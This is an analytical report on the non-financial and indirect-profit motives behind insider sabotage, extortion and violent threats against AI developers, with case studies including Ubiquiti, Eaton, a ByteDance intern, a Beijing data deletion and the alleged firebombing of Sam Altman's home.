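# Nonmonetary and indirect-profit motives in threats against AI developers

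## What counts as a nonmonetary or indirect-profit motive

A nonmonetary motive is a reason other than money to attack an organisation, such as revenge, conviction, a wish for recognition or loyalty to someone else. An attacker with an indirect-profit motive expects to make money from other people's reaction to the attack, for example by betting that a company's share price will fall when investors sell. Both differ from the usual motives for computer crime, which are to steal funds, extract a ransom or sell stolen files. They matter to AI developers, the companies that train large AI models, because some of their assets are worth attacking even for someone who could never sell them.

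### What an attacker can harm, and who the attackers are

The best-known asset is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Whoever holds them can run the model. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation's work, because a thief who copies them gets the product of its spending on data, algorithms and computing power. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitment.

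Research secrets are harder to protect than a single file. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that the techniques and know-how behind a better model are spread over source code, documents, experimental systems and people's memories, and that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal a secret.

An attacker can also harm, or threaten to harm, things that can't be stolen and sold. These include a developer's training runs (the long computations that produce a model), its staff, its reputation and, if it is a listed company, its share price. A list of assets that focuses on theft will tend to leave them out. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists sabotage of a developer's internal research alongside theft of the weights.

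People who do the harm are usually divided into insiders and external attackers, but definitions of "insider" differ. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini and colleagues, 2018) compares about a dozen published definitions. Some require current legitimate access, while others include anyone who once had it. *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (Theis, 2020) gives the wider definition used by the CERT insider-threat centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which covers a person who "has or had" authorised access. The wider definition suits a study of motive because an engineer dismissed last month has the same grievance as on the last day at work, and much of the same knowledge. Under this definition, an external attacker is someone who never had authorised access.

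### The two-question test

Motives can be sorted by whether the attacker expects money and, if so, whether the money comes from the act itself or from other people's reaction to it.

An attacker who expects no money has a nonmonetary motive. An attacker seeks direct gain when they expect money or saleable goods from the act itself, such as stolen funds, a ransom or payment for stolen files. An attacker seeks indirect profit when they expect to make money from how investors, customers or others respond to the act.

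Ransom counts as direct gain, although it also depends on a reaction, since the victim has to decide to pay. It is direct because the demand is part of the attack and the victim pays the attacker in a bargain between the two. Indirect profit involves no such bargain. The investors who sell their shares do not know they are enriching anyone, and the victim cannot end the matter by paying or refusing.

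The test is what the attacker expected to gain, whether or not they received it. An extortionist who is never paid still sought direct gain. A fund that happens to hold a bet against the victim's shares does not count as an attacker, even if it profits. The test also applies to each person separately. If a speculator hires a hacker to disrupt a company, the hacker seeks direct gain from the fee, and the speculator seeks indirect profit from the fall in the shares.

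Rivalry, the wish to advance a competing company, state or career at the target's expense, can be nonmonetary, financial or both. An engineer who takes files to a new employer may want standing, a higher salary or both. A company that sabotages a competitor may hope to pick up its customers, an indirect profit that depends on how other people react. Such cases don't have to be assigned a single motive, which would lose information, because a person can have two at once.

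The test cannot supply evidence of a motive. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in a company conference room. The criminal complaint does not describe what the engineer wanted to do with any recordings (Tucker, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026). Prosecutors later disclosed contacts between the engineer and a Saudi royal (The Hacker News, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge*, 2026). Even if the accusation is true, such contacts would be consistent with payment, loyalty to a state or pressure from one, and they may be unrelated to the device. The motive is unknown for now and should be recorded that way.

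### What motive is not

Intent is what a person means to do, and motive is why they do it. An administrator who deliberately wipes a server has the same intent whether the reason is revenge or a bribe, and one who wipes it by mistake has no motive for the damage. Identifying a motive also does not pass judgement on the person. Homoliak and colleagues observe that whistleblowers usually act out of loyalty to society while breaking a duty of secrecy, and that the standard classifications still treat them as malicious insiders. The paper uses the same label for classification only and takes no side on the ethics.

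Capability is what an attacker can do with the skill, access and resources they have. A furious former customer may have a strong motive but no means to act on it. The effect on the victim is also distinct from motive, and it is the most common source of confusion. A large loss to shareholders is no evidence that the attacker wanted them to lose money, let alone that the attacker gained from it.

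### What counts as a serious incident

From here on, a serious incident means a deliberate act that caused major loss of secrets, disruption, injury or financial damage, or that prosecutors charged as an attempt to cause such harm.

That differs from the terms in the best-known source of figures, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which the American telecommunications company compiles from the records of almost a hundred contributors. Verizon defines an incident as any security event that compromises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of an information asset, and a breach as an incident in which an unauthorised party is confirmed to have received data. Both terms include accidents, such as a letter sent to the wrong address, but not assaults on employees. A saboteur who ruined a training run without copying anything would cause an incident but not a breach, so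 counting only breaches misses much of what revenge and conviction can lead to.

Whether a secret is "major" remains a judgement, and the OpenAI case depends on it. The company reported no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. The case therefore qualifies only as a charged attempt, and only if talk in an executive conference room counts as a major secret. It probably does, because research insights are so easy to pass on.

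### How datasets record motives

Verizon sorts its cases using VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing. The VERIS documentation's page on attackers, *Actor Variables*, defines a motive field with a fixed list of values. Six of them roughly correspond to the terms defined above.

| VERIS value | Wording in VERIS | Nearest term here |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Financial or personal gain | Direct gain and indirect profit together |
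| Espionage | Espionage or competitive advantage | Rivalry; direct gain too, if the spy is paid |
| Grudge | Grudge or personal offense | Grievance |
| Ideology | Ideology or protest | Conviction |
| Fun | Fun, curiosity, or pride | Recognition, in part |
| Fear | Fear or duress | Nonmonetary, under coercion |

The other values cover convenience, help with a different attack, unintentional acts, "other" and "unknown".

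The top row is the most troublesome here because VERIS has no separate value for indirect profit. A gang that collects a ransom and a trader who profits from a crash in the victim's shares would both fall under Financial, and nobody could tell them apart from the motive field alone.

Analysts may choose as many values as apply. If an incident involves both an employee and an outsider, each gets a separate set. The shares in a table of motives can therefore add up to more than 100%. For example, among breaches at utilities in the 2026 report, espionage accounts for 71% and financial gain for 36%, so at least 7% or so involved both. The field also doesn't record which motive was the main one or which came first.

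VERIS and CERT also define insiders differently. VERIS classifies an employee who left before the incident as an external actor, under the label "former employee", while the CERT definition includes that person as an insider. Insider counts from VERIS data will therefore be lower than counts based on the wider CERT definition.

### Nickolas Sharp and Ubiquiti

The American case of Nickolas Sharp is hard to classify. Sharp was a senior developer at a publicly traded maker of wireless equipment, which the Justice Department calls only "Company-1" and SecurityWeek identifies as Ubiquiti. The fullest official account is the sentencing announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (2023).

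In December 2020, while interviewing for a job elsewhere, Sharp misused his administrative access to download gigabytes of confidential data. The company put him on the team repairing the damage. In January 2021, posing as an anonymous outside hacker, he demanded 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million, to return the data and reveal a supposed remaining weakness. The company refused, and he published some of the files. On March 24 the FBI searched his home, and he lied to the agents. Several days later, posing as an anonymous whistleblower, he planted news stories blaming the breach on an unidentified hacker. Between March 30 and 31 the company's shares fell by about 20%, losing more than $4 billion in market value. Sharp pleaded guilty in February 2023. That May he was sentenced to six years in prison and ordered to pay $1,590,487 in restitution.

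Sharp's ransom demand is easy to classify as direct gain. The theft a month earlier looks like direct gain too, but only because we know the demand followed. On the day of the download, it could have been the work of an employee who was planning to leave and wanted material for the next job, or who had a grievance. Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023) reports Sharp's own explanation, which the judge rejected, that the plan began as an "unsanctioned security drill".

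Publishing the files after the refusal could have been a way to press for payment or to punish, and the record does not show which.

Sharp may have planted the stories out of grievance or to protect himself. In the office's announcement of the plea, *Former Employee Of Technology Company Pleads Guilty To Stealing Confidential Data* (2023), U.S. Attorney Damian Williams said that Sharp "retaliated" when he did not get the ransom. That would make the motive a grievance, though an odd one, since the supposed wrong was the company's refusal to pay a ransom. The dates support self-protection at least as strongly. Sharp sent the ransom note around January, but the stories appeared within days of the search of his home, and they blamed somebody else. Both motives may well have been at work. "Retaliated" is a prosecutor's description in a press release, and none of the three counts Sharp admitted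 (intentional damage to a protected computer, wire fraud and false statements to the FBI) depends on why he planted the stories.

There is no sign of indirect profit. The office does not mention a trade in the company's shares in any of its three announcements. The four original charges, described in *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data* (2021), did not include securities fraud or market manipulation. They were the three counts that Sharp later admitted and one of transmitting an interstate threat.

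Under the two-question test, this was not market manipulation. If Sharp had bet against the shares before planting the same stories, the motive would have been indirect profit, even though the shares would have fallen by the same amount. Without a bet or some other expected payment, the $4 billion loss is an effect rather than a motive, and "market harm" is a better name for it. The law might classify it differently. The absence of a securities charge proves little either way, because prosecutors do not have to bring every charge that the facts might support. The causal claim also needs some care, because the office describes the stories as "resulting in" the loss in its headline on the sentencing, but describes the loss as following the stories in the account beneath it.

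An analyst using VERIS would probably code the case as an internal actor with the motives Financial and Grudge. That coding is defensible, but it leaves out the order of events, which is the most instructive part of the case.

### Why a defender might care

Intel (2015) argued in a paper on attackers' motivations that knowing the motive narrows the list of likely targets. A criminal after profit takes what converts easily into cash, while someone who wants notoriety ignores anything the public will not notice. Motive also affects persistence, so a spy who acts from national conviction may work quietly for years.

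Motive also bears on the kind of harm. Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (keeping data from the wrong people), integrity (keeping it unaltered) and availability (keeping it usable). Theis links an insider's choice among these targets to motive, associating theft of intellectual property with business advantage and sabotage of computer systems with revenge for a perceived injustice. A developer that worries only about copying is therefore unprepared for sabotage by an insider who wants revenge.

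Refusing to pay deters extortionists by removing their reward, but it doesn't deter someone who wants to hurt the company or needs somebody else to take the blame. Ubiquiti refused, and its market value later fell by about two thousand times the ransom. The case shows how poorly an attacker's potential gain predicts the victim's loss. It doesn't show that Ubiquiti should have paid, since Sharp might have planted the stories anyway once the FBI was investigating him.

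Motive is more useful before an attack than during one, because it helps a defender decide which assets need protection from people who do not want to sell them. There is still a reasonable case for paying less attention to it. The full text of Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) remarks that motives tend to mirror who is behind an attack. If so, a defender who knows the type of attacker learns little more from the motive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues match their five security levels to attackers' operational capacity, which a defender can plan against without knowing the motive. Motive is also often hidden during an attack, so a defender can seldom use it to understand a particular attacker. The ransom note sent to Ubiquiti, for example, appeared to come from an outsider who wanted money, but its author was on the team responding to it.

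## Grievance and revenge among insiders

An insider has a grievance when they believe a particular organisation or person has wronged them, whether or not they are right. The insider may have been discriminated against by a manager, or may be unable to accept a bad review they earned. Some aggrieved insiders want redress, such as an apology or their job back, which an employer can sometimes give. Others want revenge on whoever they hold responsible.

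Dissatisfaction is broader than grievance. A programmer may find the work dull and the pay poor without feeling wronged. A principled objector thinks that someone is doing wrong, but to other people or the public. One rough way to tell a grievance from an objection is to ask whether the reason to act would disappear if the company made amends to this one person. Often it would disappear only partly. For example, an engineer who loses a project for raising a safety concern has both an objection and a grievance.

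### The 2005 study of insider sabotage

Detailed evidence on vengeful insiders is scarce, and much of it comes from a single American project. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005), by a team from the US Secret Service and CERT, examined 49 incidents of sabotage in the United States between 1996 and 2002. The team found cases through news and court databases and Secret Service investigations, then read court records and investigators' reports and interviewed representatives of 25 companies and 39 police or prosecutors' agencies. For each case, they worked backwards from the first damage to the moment when the insider had the idea, and answered several hundred set questions. They calculated the percentages for each question using only the cases where the files held an answer.

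| Finding | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Revenge was at least part of the motive | 84% |
| The insider held a grievance beforehand | 85% |
| A specific event or series of events triggered the attack | 92% |
| The insider had more than one motive | 57% |
| The insider had already left the organisation | 59% |
| The insider's behaviour had caused concern beforehand | 80% |
| The insider had not considered how severe the consequences could be | 85% |

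The trigger was usually related to work. It was job loss in 47% of cases, a dispute with a current or former employer in 20%, and a demotion or transfer in 13%. In one milder case, a city employee who had missed a promotion to finance director deleted files from two computers the day before the new director took office. Of the insiders who had left their jobs, 48% had been fired and 7% laid off, but 38% had resigned, so people who leave voluntarily may also hold a grudge.

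Keeney and colleagues coded several related motives separately from revenge. A wish to address a grievance appears in 41% of cases, about half as often as revenge. Dissatisfaction with company policies and dissatisfaction with company culture each appear in 12%. Although 85% of the insiders held a grievance, only 57% had struck other people as disgruntled.

The figure on consequences matters for deterrence, because the threat of prison does little to stop someone who isn't thinking about prison. It is also the least reliable number in the table. The researchers interviewed only one of the insiders, so they had to judge the others' state of mind from case files and from what investigators and employers remembered. The figure on revenge is also uncertain, but less so, because people sometimes state that motive. One employee told police that he had defaced the company's website because he was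 angry about a suspension.

The 84% figure for revenge applies to insider sabotage, not to all insider attacks. In CERT's wider collection, greed was the typical reason for fraud. Keeney and colleagues included only cases in which the insider's main goal was to sabotage some part of the organisation or harm a particular person. They excluded cases motivated mainly by financial gain or the theft of information or property. This selection partly explains the high figure, since many people who set out to do harm would be expected to want revenge.

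The sample also probably underrepresents cases that were settled privately, since companies often keep such incidents quiet and prosecutors charged 90% of the insiders in it. The losses varied widely. The most expensive incident cost "tens of millions of dollars", and at one defence manufacturer a fired system administrator's hidden program deleted the only copy of critical software, which cost the company more than $10 million and led to some 80 layoffs. But 42% of the organisations lost $20,000 or less, so much of the sample would not count as serious incidents. The published percentages don't show whether revenge was more or less common among the costly cases.

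### How a grievance turns into sabotage

Most people with a grievance never damage anything, so a grievance alone can't explain an attack. CERT tried to explain the other factors with a model of the insider's path from disposition to attack, described in *Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006) and *A Risk Mitigation Model* (Cappelli, Moore and Shaw, 2006).

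The path to insider revenge starts with a person's existing dispositions, which the researchers group into serious mental health disorders, personality problems (such as chronic grudges), poor social skills or decision-making, and a history of breaking rules. The person then forms an expectation that the employer doesn't meet, perhaps about a bonus, a promotion, recognition, or control over a system that the person built and has come to regard as their own. Something then makes matters worse, such as a new supervisor, a reprimand, a divorce or a dismissal. Warning signs follow in the person's behaviour, such as quarrels and absences, and often on the network, where the insider may prepare an attack while still employed.

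Managers' responses to a disgruntled insider can raise or lower the risk of revenge. Band and colleagues used system dynamics, a method that represents a problem as a set of feedback loops. In one loop, a sanction adds to the insider's stress, the stress strengthens the desire to get even, the insider breaks more rules, and management responds with more sanctions. Dismissal may solve the immediate problem but create a larger one if the person can still get into the system. Leniency is also risky, because an insider who breaks rules without anyone noticing may lose their fear of the consequences and go further.

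Band and colleagues illustrate the model with a database administrator at a US government agency. She had letters of commendation and a place in an executive training programme. A few years later, doctors diagnosed her with a depressive disorder, and her performance declined. Male colleagues overrode her technical decisions and called her contractors without her knowledge. She complained to human resources, which did nothing, and her supervisor demoted her. She filed a discrimination complaint and took a job elsewhere. When she heard that the complaint had failed, she logged in remotely and deleted critical data. The agency was having trouble with its backups, and 115 employees spent 1,800 hours on the recovery.

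The paper seems too quick to attribute her need for revenge to the mental health disorder. She had tried two official channels and got nothing from either, and the attack followed the second refusal rather than the diagnosis. Band and colleagues themselves observe that mental health problems were not prevalent among the saboteurs. The case is a better argument for handling complaints properly than for watching employees who are ill.

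The critical path model is similar to CERT's. The clinical psychologist Eric Shaw developed the original version from ten in-depth cases. It begins with personal predispositions, followed by personal and professional stress and then troubling behaviour. Management does too little or the wrong thing in response, which helps bring about an attack. In 2015, Shaw and Laura Sellers published in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal, the version that insider-risk specialists now know as the critical path. CERT's model puts more weight on disappointed expectations and technical preparation, while Shaw's treats the organisation's failed response as a separate stage.

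Neither model has been rigorously tested in this work. CERT's researchers chose 30 sabotage cases with enough detail for their model, drawn from the 2005 study and the files of PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre. They then checked the finished model against cases they already had. They call it descriptive and say that a predictive model would need more data. Shaw also co-authored both CERT papers, so the agreement between the two models is weaker support than agreement between separate teams would be.

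Some of the supporting percentages look stronger than they are. Cappelli and colleagues report unmet expectations in 100% of cases, but they had data for only 25 cases, and their examples, which include job dissatisfaction, a supervisor's demands and overestimated abilities, would apply to almost any employee. They also report stress, sanctions or some other precipitating event in 97% of cases, but these events include a new supervisor and a transfer between departments.

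More fundamentally, if both punishment and its absence can lead to an attack, the model's account of sanctions can fit almost any case after the fact. To be useful in advance, the model would have to identify the people for whom a reprimand makes matters worse. Researchers can't learn that by studying attackers alone. They would have to compare attackers with employees who had the same dispositions, disappointments and reprimands but did not attack.

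### What warning signs are worth

The lack of a comparison group matters most for the finding that 80% of saboteurs had caused concern beforehand. The concerning behaviour included lateness, truancy, arguments with colleagues and poor performance, and many harmless people behave in the same ways.

Suppose a developer employs 5,000 people, and one of them will commit sabotage this year. Suppose also that 10% of the others do something that worries a colleague, and that the future saboteur has an 80% chance of doing so. About 500 employees will then have worried a colleague. The chance that any given one of them is the saboteur is about 1 in 625, which is eight times the chance for an employee picked at random but still very small.

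Rarer signs are more informative. In 20% of the cases in the 2005 study, the insider had made a direct threat to harm the organisation or a person. If only one in a thousand harmless employees ever does that, the same company would have about five such employees, and the chance that an employee who makes a threat is the saboteur would be about 1 in 26. But a company that waited for threats would miss four out of five saboteurs. It might also never hear of a threat, because only one of the insiders threatened the target directly, and all of those who made threats voiced them to people the attack did not affect. In 31% of all cases, someone else, most often a colleague, knew something of the insider's plans, intentions or activities.

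Warning signs probably also seem more predictive in hindsight than they were. After a colleague wipes a server, people remember the odd remarks and unexplained absences, but they have no reason to remember similar behavior by everyone else.

All this limits what a company can reasonably do about the signs, but it doesn't make them useless. A worrying pattern may justify a conversation, an offer of help or a closer look at somebody's access when they are about to lose their job, but not treating the person as a saboteur. With odds of 1 in 625, a company that did so would wrong hundreds of innocent employees, which by CERT's own account is likely to produce grievances. Band and colleagues asked for research on base rates partly because, without it, nobody knows how common the risk factors are among people who never attack.

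### Davis Lu and Eaton

Davis Lu's case closely follows CERT's sequence. Lu worked as a software developer for Eaton, a power-management company, from 2007 to 2019. According to the U.S. Justice Department, a corporate realignment in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and his access to systems, and he then began to sabotage the company's network. By August 2019 he had introduced code that crashed systems and stopped colleagues from logging in. He had also prepared code that would lock everyone out if the company disabled his account. The lockout code took effect that September, when Eaton put him on leave and asked for his laptop, and it affected thousands of users around the world.

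A jury convicted Lu in March 2025 of causing intentional damage to protected computers. In August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release. The longest prison term in the 2005 study was 41 months.

The offence does not depend on motive, so the evidence for revenge is circumstantial, but it is strong. The sabotage began after Lu lost standing, and he tied the lockout to his own removal, which is hard to explain as anything but retaliation prepared in advance. Suspending him was what a cautious employer would do, but it triggered the lockout. The better time to look for trouble was the previous year, after the realignment.

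### The ByteDance intern

An aggrieved insider at an AI developer can sabotage model training, and the damage is hard to distinguish from ordinary failure. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern named Tian Keyu in August 2024. That October, it confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered" with model training (Fortune, 2024). It said that commercial projects were unaffected. It also said that rumours of more than 8,000 affected processors and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated (TechNode, 2024).

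In a notice to staff that November, ByteDance said that Tian had attacked a research project's training in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team shared out resources. According to people inside the company cited by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 in *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), Tian repeatedly denied responsibility, blamed another intern and complained to the police about rumours, and ByteDance went to court partly because of those denials. The company sought 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. Insurance Journal (2024) noted that a suit against an intern for such a sum is unusual in China.

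Tian has since changed his account. In a podcast interview in October 2026, he admitted interfering with another intern's programs about five times over ten days. He said that the other intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources and stopping their work, and that complaints to the team's leader had changed nothing. He also said that he had never been short of processors himself, and called his motive a "plain sense of justice". 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports another interview in which he said he had wanted to free computing power for other researchers and called what he did a vigilante act.

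Former colleagues dispute nearly all of this. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) summarises a document setting out their account, which three of them support under their own names. They say that the sabotage affected two projects over about four months, and that they spent weeks rerunning jobs and searching logs for intermittent faults while Tian took part in meetings about the cause. If so, he was in much the same position as Nickolas Sharp, who helped Ubiquiti investigate his own theft. *双面田柯宇* (2026), from the business site 虎嗅网, sets out their case against his stated motive. They argue that the first project affected, in March 2024, used fewer than a hundred processors, so there was no monopoly to protest against, and that the alleged methods wasted computing power instead of releasing it to anyone else. This is one side's account, and Tian had not answered the new allegations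 when the article appeared.

If, as the colleagues argue, the sabotage began in March, on a small project and before any real competition for processors, ByteDance's explanation of anger over resources doesn't fit the beginning very well either. That anger might explain a later shift to the larger project, but the documents contain no convincing explanation for the start.

The competing accounts also lead to different classifications. ByteDance describes a grievance, with an employee angry about how his own team treated him or his work. Tian says he acted for colleagues who had been too timid to act for themselves, which is closer to conviction, although he targeted one person and seems to have resented that person a good deal. Both accounts could be partly true. Because the start date, scale and method are all disputed, an analyst should record the motive as a probable grievance and mark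 it as contested.

The lawsuit has not settled the question. The trial court found a breach of contract and ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, but rejected ByteDance's claim for 8 million and its demand for an apology. According to reports of the ruling, he also forfeited his internship wages, while Tian says the 500,000 roughly equals those wages plus some of the company's legal costs. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. A paper with Tian as first author won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in December 2024, and investors have since put nearly $30 million into his start-up.

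### A deletion without a known grievance

A later case in Beijing probably wasn't revenge, though it resembles it. On 3 September 2024, an engineer surnamed Wang, who worked in a company's AI short-drama department, logged in to an old computing cluster that his department no longer had permission to use. He couldn't find his department's folder. He then opened the AI games department's folder, started deleting everything in it and went home. The deletion ran for more than 17 hours before operations staff traced it to his computer. It affected about 89 terabytes, including the games department's own models and their training data, and halted that department's research.

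The technology site IT之家 calls Wang's case Beijing's first criminal case over damage to AI models (*北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判*, 2026). He received five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer information system and had to pay the company about 204,000 yuan. He lost his appeal in June 2026.

Wang was clearing space for side work, according to the headline of a report by the Chongqing news site 华龙网, *员工为干私活腾空间用代码17小时删光公司89TB数据，被判赔20.4万元* (2026). Without that report, the facts could easily suggest a feud between departments. If the headline is right, the nearest VERIS value is convenience, because Wang wanted the games department's disk space and had no quarrel with the department. In that case, a search for resentful employees would not have found him.

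## Conviction, fear of AI and hostility from outside

Conviction is the belief that an attack serves a cause. Unlike a grievance, it requires no history with the target, so it can motivate people who have never worked for an AI developer or met anyone who does. The cause might be preventing human extinction, protecting jobs, keeping AI out of weapons or making powerful models free to everyone.

An apology or a payment may settle a personal grievance, but only a change in what the company does would satisfy someone who thinks it is endangering the world.

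Fear of AI differs from conviction. A translator afraid of losing work to a chatbot is worried about their own future and may come to feel wronged by the company that makes it, while someone afraid for humanity has the beginnings of a cause. Either fear becomes a motive for an attack only if the person decides that an attack would help, and hardly anyone does. In VERIS, an attacker who is frightened of AI belongs under Ideology, because the Fear value is meant for people under coercion.

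### Illness and notoriety

Psychiatrists generally use "delusion" for a fixed false belief that others in the person's community do not share. The belief that advanced AI could wipe out humanity doesn't fit this definition, whether or not it is true, because many people hold it, including some AI researchers. But a man who attacks a chatbot company because he believes it is beaming messages into his flat has a personal grievance based on a delusion.

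Illness can also change how a person acts on a belief they already hold. Someone may hold a fairly common belief about AI and then, in a psychotic episode, conclude that they must kill somebody because of it. The motive is still conviction. But the illness may explain why this person acted when thousands of others with the same belief did not, and a court may hold them less responsible because they were ill.

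A signed manifesto doesn't distinguish an attacker who seeks notoriety from one with a cause, because the second usually wants attention too. A more useful test is whether the person put any effort into the cause earlier, when it brought them no fame.

### The attack of 10 April 2026

The best-documented alleged attack motivated by belief against an AI developer is the firebombing of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, is accused of the attack and has pleaded not guilty to the state charges. The account below comes from the authorities unless another source is given.

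The FBI's account comes from an agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026). It alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns. The top of a driveway gate caught fire, and nobody reported an injury. At about 5 a.m. he arrived at OpenAI's headquarters and struck the glass doors with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document.

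The document had three parts. The first, "Your Last Warning", bore Moreno-Gama's name. Its author wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman and that, if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example". It also listed what appeared to be the names and addresses of AI companies' chief executives, board members and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction" and the danger of AI. The third was a letter telling Altman, if he lived, to treat his survival as a divine sign that he should redeem himself. Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college on the same day.

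Prosecutors say the attack took weeks to prepare. At a bail hearing in May, covered in Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, the assistant district attorney said that Moreno-Gama had rented a car, obtained a gun and ammunition, driven from Texas and bought kerosene. The judge accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in custody, citing the "lengthy" planning. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that two days after the attack, a housekeeper found a firearm in a hotel room registered to him. Maxwell, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, also reports that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned the hotel to ask for a late checkout on his behalf, and were considering whether he had help, though the call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

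He faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, with possible sentences from 19 years to life. He also faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10 years. The federal definition of a firearm includes incendiary devices such as Molotov cocktails.

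Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported on 8 July that the court had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which a judge would decide whether the evidence justified a trial. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time and was receiving treatment. His diagnosis made him eligible for diversion, which allows a court to order treatment in place of prosecution, but the defence was not pursuing it then. The outcome of the August hearing is unclear, and the charges should be treated as unproven.

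### Conviction or a mental health crisis?

Both the prosecution and the defence accept that the defendant cared about the danger of AI. Prosecutors rely on the document, and his lawyer, Diamond Ward, told reporters that he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger, according to Newsday (2026). The two sides disagree about why he went to Altman's house. Ward attributes the visit to a mental health crisis "and not any desire to harm", and in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) she calls the case "a property crime at best".

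About two years before the attack, Moreno-Gama joined an online forum run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. By January 2026 he was writing about extinction on Substack. He began seeing a psychiatrist in February, and his parents describe his mental health problems as recent. His interest in the danger of AI therefore seems to predate the illness, or at least anyone's awareness of it, which is some evidence against the idea that psychosis produced the belief. The dates don't show what turned the belief into a plan to kill. His weeks of preparation don't settle that either, since people with psychosis can plan.

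Notoriety fits less well as a motive. The author signed the document and sent it out, but his stated reason was to prove his sincerity to people he hoped would follow him. He had also spent two years on a campaign forum, which was unlikely to make him famous quickly. Nothing public suggests that he expected money or had any personal dealings with Altman. If the allegations are true, the best coding is conviction, with a note that illness may have contributed. VERIS has no value for illness, so the note would have to go elsewhere in the record.

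The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, said in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that it would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. The passages made public are aimed at executives and investors. Someone who tries to stop a company by killing the person who runs it is acting on conviction even if they have no opinion about any law, so the motive doesn't depend on whether the attack was terrorism.

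### The gunfire two days later

At about 1:40 a.m. on Sunday 12 April, police responded to reports of gunfire near Sam Altman's home. They traced a car to an address nearby, arrested two people in their twenties and seized three firearms, according to The Next Web's *Two arrested after gunfire near Sam Altman's home, days after Molotov attack* (2026).

The reported gunfire at Sam Altman's home may not have been a second attack, although early coverage suggested it was. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (2026) cites police as saying that shots hit the house. The San Francisco Standard reported that a car had stopped outside and the passenger had appeared to fire a round. But an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the incident had no connection to Altman and that there was no indication anyone had targeted his home. This statement deserves some weight because OpenAI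 had little reason to play down a real attack on its chief executive two days after a firebombing.

Police also booked both people for negligent discharge of a firearm, an offence of carelessness. If that charge is right, there was no deliberate act against Altman and so no motive to classify. Evidence of intent could still have emerged later, and the outcome of the two arrests is unclear. Until there is such evidence, the incident should be recorded as gunfire with an unknown cause, because little more than the date and the address supports calling it anti-AI violence.

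### Threats against Anthropic

Staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have also been threatened. In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal described threats against them, including some from a man who alleged that something had been stolen from him. If he held the company responsible, his motive was a grievance, whether or not the theft happened. Outsiders can have grievances too. When a developer has millions of users, any of them might come to feel cheated by it, and few will have views about the future of humanity.

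The South Korean case is milder still. In November 2026 a man in his 40s, frustrated with Claude's answers, told the chatbot that he would "blow up" Anthropic's headquarters in California. Anthropic passed his message and user information to the FBI, which contacted the South Korean police. On 2 December officers searched his home near Seoul for explosives, and local media reported that a tactical unit was also sent. They found nothing hazardous and closed the case. The police said the threat was apparently a joke, according to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026), an AFP report.

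He seems to have lost his temper with a chatbot, if that counts as a motive. He made the threat to the chatbot itself, perhaps without expecting anyone to read it, and he was an ocean away from the building. The police could only confirm that he had no explosives by looking, so the search may have been reasonable, but it still meant armed officers at his door.

The South Korean threat is not a serious incident because it caused no major harm and nobody charged the man with attempting any. The wording of the threats to Anthropic's staff is not enough to make them serious incidents, although a threat that closed an office for a week might count as major disruption. The April firebombing is a serious incident because prosecutors charged it as attempted murder, even though the physical damage was a burnt gate.

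### What a count would include

No one appears to publish a regular count of attacks on AI developers and their data centres. Verizon's figures can't serve as one because they leave out assaults on employees.

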